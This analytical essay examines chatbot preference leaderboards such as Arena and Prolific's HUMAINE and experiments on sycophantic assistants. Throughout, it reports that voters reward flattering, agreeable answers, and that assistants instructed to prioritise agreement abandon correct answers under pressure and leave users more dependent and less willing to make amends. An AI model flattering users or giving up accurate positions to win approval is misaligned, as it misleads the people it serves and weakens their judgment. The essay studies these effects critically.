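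Participants then compare the models on four qualities: how well each did the task, how it communicated, how smoothly it handled the conversation, and how trustworthy and safe it seemed. They also choose an overall winner or a tie. A language model checks for careless messages, and Prolific removes anyone who receives three warnings, which affected under 1.6% of the sample.

The conversations differ from Arena's. In the paper's data, 72% were requests for information, 11% for personal advice and only 2% for technical help. Health was the most common subject. Prolific also weights its results to match census figures. Arena would need to know who its voters are to do the same.

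Prolific sells access to participants and promotes its "diverse, representative pool" of them in *Beyond Technical Evals*, so it gains if developers lose confidence in open voting. Its panel isn't a random sample of the public, because it contains only people who sign up for paid online studies.

HUMAINE offers some evidence on whether it matters who votes. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models and found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

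These shifts are a poor guide to how an individual votes, even though they sound large. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on the votes up to June 2026, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. But a slight preference shared by thousands of voters can still move a model several places when the models ranked near it have almost the same score.

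If the same holds on Arena, an unrepresentative mix of ages or nationalities would change the ranking more than it would change the basic effects of agreement or style. But HUMAINE's groups don't include programmers or AI enthusiasts, and Arena's voters probably differ most from everyone else in technical experience.

### What won votes in HUMAINE

By June 2026, HUMAINE had 23,707 participants and 50,769 votes with a winner, covering 51 models. A language model scored the conversations for features such as flattery, and Prolific used 49,383 of the votes to estimate how much each feature mattered.

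It reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so two evenly matched answers each have odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.33 raises those odds to 1.33, which is a win rate of 1.33 / 2.33, or 57%. A ratio below 1 means that the feature goes with losing. The ratios below are for an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on the feature, and the win rates assume that the two answers are otherwise evenly matched:

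| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Win rate | Odds ratio, model strength held fixed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 57% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 48% | 0.96 | 49% |

In HUMAINE, with model strength held fixed, substance was worth about 43 points on Arena's scale, sycophancy 20 and verbosity −7, so wordier answers had no advantage. Arena's length coefficient of August 2024 was also worth 43 points, which means length counted for as much on Arena as substance did in HUMAINE.

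The sycophancy figure falls a lot when model strength is held fixed, because the pooled figure also reflects which models flatter more. The same is true of the raw win rates for tone on Arena.

Odds ratios multiply, so their logarithms show how much of the effect remains:

1 − ln 1.12 / ln 1.33 = 1 − 0.113 / 0.285 ≈ 0.60

About 60% of the pooled effect therefore came from differences between models. The ratio fell when model strength was held fixed, which implies that the more popular models gave more flattering answers on average. Prolific instead blames weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But weak models lose more often, so if they flattered more, flattering answers would have done worse in the pooled votes, and the ratio would have risen when model strength was held fixed.

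The remaining effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 1.15. It also gives some reason to doubt the agreeableness margin in Arena votes, which does not account for model strength. On Arena, the more agreeable answer won 59% of battles where the two answers differed in agreeableness. If differences between models explained the same share of that advantage, the figure would fall to about 54%. This estimate is rough because the two studies define their features differently.

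Prolific's headline claim is that voters reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1. For every win by a less effective answer that was wordier or more flattering, there were 2.5 wins by a more effective answer that was neither. The gap between these two kinds of win narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Prolific says this is because newer models are closer in substance, so surface appeal decides more votes.

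These results all depend on the language model's scores, which would be biased if the model mistook warmth for flattery. Outsiders can't rescore the conversations, because Prolific keeps them private to stop developers from training on them.

### Scale's users and Chinese voters

Scale AI found that users of SEAL Showdown, like Arena's voters, preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw rates also reflect which models write long answers, but the preference for length remained when Scale accounted for model strength. Scale does not report a coefficient comparable to Arena's 43 points.

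Showdown's users are verified account holders with a median age of 31, and 89% of them attend or have attended university. Scale classified their education from their résumés, so many of them may have applied to Scale for paid work. Only 12% of their prompts involve coding, about half of Arena's share, which suggests that programmers aren't the only people who prefer long answers.

Like Prolific, Scale has a commercial stake in its leaderboard. Under its rules, Scale may not give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, but it may provide similar data that is at least 60 days old.

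Zheng and colleagues built FlagEval-Arena at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), with support from a Chinese state research grant. They opened the site in September 2024 and promoted it on the social networks WeChat and Douyin to reach people outside the AI community. In a sample of about 2,000 prompts, 68% sought information, 13% involved writing and 8% were about programming.

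When Zheng and colleagues applied Arena's style correction, the models' scores moved closer together, and some models with wordy or heavily formatted answers fell from the top. They warn against concluding that style had won these models their votes, because models with well-formatted answers also tended to cover more. They give no style coefficients, so their votes support the direction of Arena's finding but not its size.

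Scale's users preferred slower answers, but FlagEval's users strongly preferred models that answered quickly over those that reasoned first.

FlagEval's voters were also more decisive. Ties and "both bad" votes made up 15% of the total, against 36% in an older sample from Arena. Zheng and colleagues think this is because FlagEval lets voters mark an answer as slightly or much better. There must be other ways to get decisive votes, because HUMAINE offers a single tie button and has a tie rate of 10% for the overall winner. Longer conversations or payment may also help people decide.

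None of these three projects gives a win rate for refusals, so they barely test the refusal penalty. HUMAINE's conversations may rarely raise the issue, since 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie. The closest evidence from people outside Arena is still the experiment with mock chatbots, in which participants preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal.

### Why length won on Arena but not in HUMAINE

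The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because HUMAINE's verbosity score is probably not a count of words or tokens. Prolific reports that only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. If Prolific had counted tokens, almost no pairs would have tied, and an odds ratio of 0.94 would mean that the longer answer won nearly half the time. The 15% figure makes more sense if a language model rated verbosity on a coarse scale and most pairs tied.

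Such a rating may measure padding rather than length. Its correlation with substance is −0.02, even though full answers usually need more words. Prolific writes that wordy but empty answers lose and that long, complete answers win because they are complete. Participants complained of "walls of text" but still chose some of the models that wrote them. People who dislike padding but want full answers could produce both HUMAINE's result and Arena's. Prolific has the conversations, so it could check this by repeating the analysis with token counts.

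The statistical controls are a less likely explanation. Both projects control for model strength, and in HUMAINE this only changes the ratio from 0.94 to 0.96. Arena also adjusts for formatting, but its length coefficient would be slightly higher without that adjustment.

A general change in taste is also unlikely. Arena's style coefficients were stable up to July 2025, about when HUMAINE's votes begin, and Scale's users still preferred longer answers that September. The votes from *RSI Arena* in autumn 2026 are also evidence against such a change, though they covered a few unusual chatbots. The choice of models could matter more. If the newest models all write at length, a few hundred extra words may make little difference to voters. Arena could test both explanations by publishing style coefficients for its 2026 votes, with separate figures for the models that HUMAINE also covers.

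Conversation length is a more likely explanation. Someone who reads two long answers in each of six rounds may tire of them sooner than someone who reads one pair. Researchers can test this with LMArena's 2025 release, which includes token counts and the full conversations. If 18% of the 140,000 battles are multi-turn, there are about 25,000 of them, enough to estimate a separate coefficient for answer length to within roughly 0.03. A coefficient near zero in those battles would explain much of the difference between the sites. Comparing coding prompts with other requests in the same data would show whether the subject matters.

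No existing data can isolate the effect of HUMAINE's instructions. HUMAINE asks participants to bring a topic they care about and rate specific qualities before choosing a winner, which may make them think harder about substance. But a single factor explains 65% of the variation across the five ratings, so people seem to form one overall impression and rate everything in line with it. A new experiment could measure the effect by asking half the participants only for the overall winner.

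### Experiments that vary agreement

Votes can show that agreeable answers win more often, but not that agreement is the reason. To test whether agreement itself matters, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built three assistants from the same version of GPT-4o in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and offered several perspectives, and one challenged the user's reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting.

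In the last of five studies, 500 Americans described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabeled assistants, in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity. Participants explained only their own choice, so these answers don't show that they found all three assistants equally useful.

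An earlier study in the same paper gives a more direct comparison. In it, 391 people each discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant and then rated its support. The sycophantic assistant scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognising their worth and 0.54 higher for understanding and care. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

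In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), about 1,600 of the 2,405 participants read a reply to an imagined dilemma, and 800 discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat. The replies either endorsed what the person had done or disapproved of it. Participants did rate the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chats, those who received endorsing replies were 13% more willing to return to the assistant for similar questions.

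This result differs from the advice ratings in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, perhaps because the comparison assistants were different. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral one, whereas the one in the *Science* experiments told people they had done wrong. Part of the gap could therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for praise. A warm manner doesn't seem to be the cause, since Cheng and colleagues varied how human and friendly the replies sounded and found no clear effect of this on its own on ratings of quality.

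Commercial assistants already agree with their users a great deal, so it also matters what happens when a developer changes this default. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three personas they created through instructions. The objective persona was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, the soft-sycophantic persona was allowed to disagree gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona was told to put agreement above accuracy.

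Naveed and Fain ran two studies with different people. In the first, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and rated the assistant on five-point scales. In the second, 198 participants each wrote two emails and revised them after feedback. Naveed and Fain also measured how often each persona still had the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one.

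| Persona | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Unmodified model | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The persona that best resisted pressure received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. But extra sycophancy did not clearly raise ratings above those of the unmodified model, which was already agreeable. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have been too small to detect a slight gain. If approval levels off in this way, a developer would lose votes by making a typical model more critical but gain few by making it more flattering. Arena voters fit that pattern, since they penalize undeserved correction much more than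 they reward undeserved agreement.

The objective persona may also have lost approval because of its tone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary tone and agreement separately. The participants also did not see the questions the researchers used to measure accuracy, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

The experiments probably overstate how much agreement helps an answer win in ordinary battles. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, gives the sycophantic assistant about a 70% chance of beating either of the others, compared with 59% for the more agreeable answer on Arena. The researchers made their assistants unusually different from one another and asked only about personal matters. Two commercial models answering an Arena prompt will usually differ less, and many prompts contain nothing to affirm.

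The effect went in the same direction in all the experiments, but they aren't fully independent. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, the company behind HUMAINE, as did Naveed and Fain, and the participants in the *Science* experiments were also Americans. People in countries where advisers are expected to be blunter or more deferential may react differently.

### Liking an answer and being well served by it

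The answer people like is often also the one that helps them. In HUMAINE, substance influenced votes more than sycophancy did, at least as judged by a language model. But Prolific found that answers whose confidence better matched the evidence lost slightly more often than they won, with an odds ratio of 0.91. Voters who haven't checked an answer may mistake justified doubt for weakness.

In Naveed and Fain's email task, sycophancy did not measurably lower the quality of the final drafts. A language model graded the drafts without knowing which of the four personas had helped, and it rated them about equally good for all four. The tasks were simple complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, where even a flattering assistant can point out a missing detail. The result may not hold for work in which an unnoticed mistake matters more.

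The evidence of harm is stronger for advice about conflicts. In the *Science* experiments, the people who rated the endorsing replies more highly also became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. After the live chats, their belief that they had been right was 25% higher than in the other group, and their willingness to make amends was 10% lower. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

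Whether this left them worse off depends on who was at fault. In the imagined dilemmas, a large online community had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so endorsement pushed participants away from that judgment. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also measured intentions, not later behaviour.

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt better understood than users of the neutral one. By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends or family.

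Users of the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real social life, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant. They spent no less time with other people, and the study found no difference in how well they felt other people understood them. The difference in satisfaction is small and self-reported, and the researchers had registered the outcome as exploratory. The researchers had also chosen topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Still, if participants had voted at the end of any of those conversations, they would probably have chosen the sycophantic assistant, and their votes would not have reflected the later difference in satisfaction.
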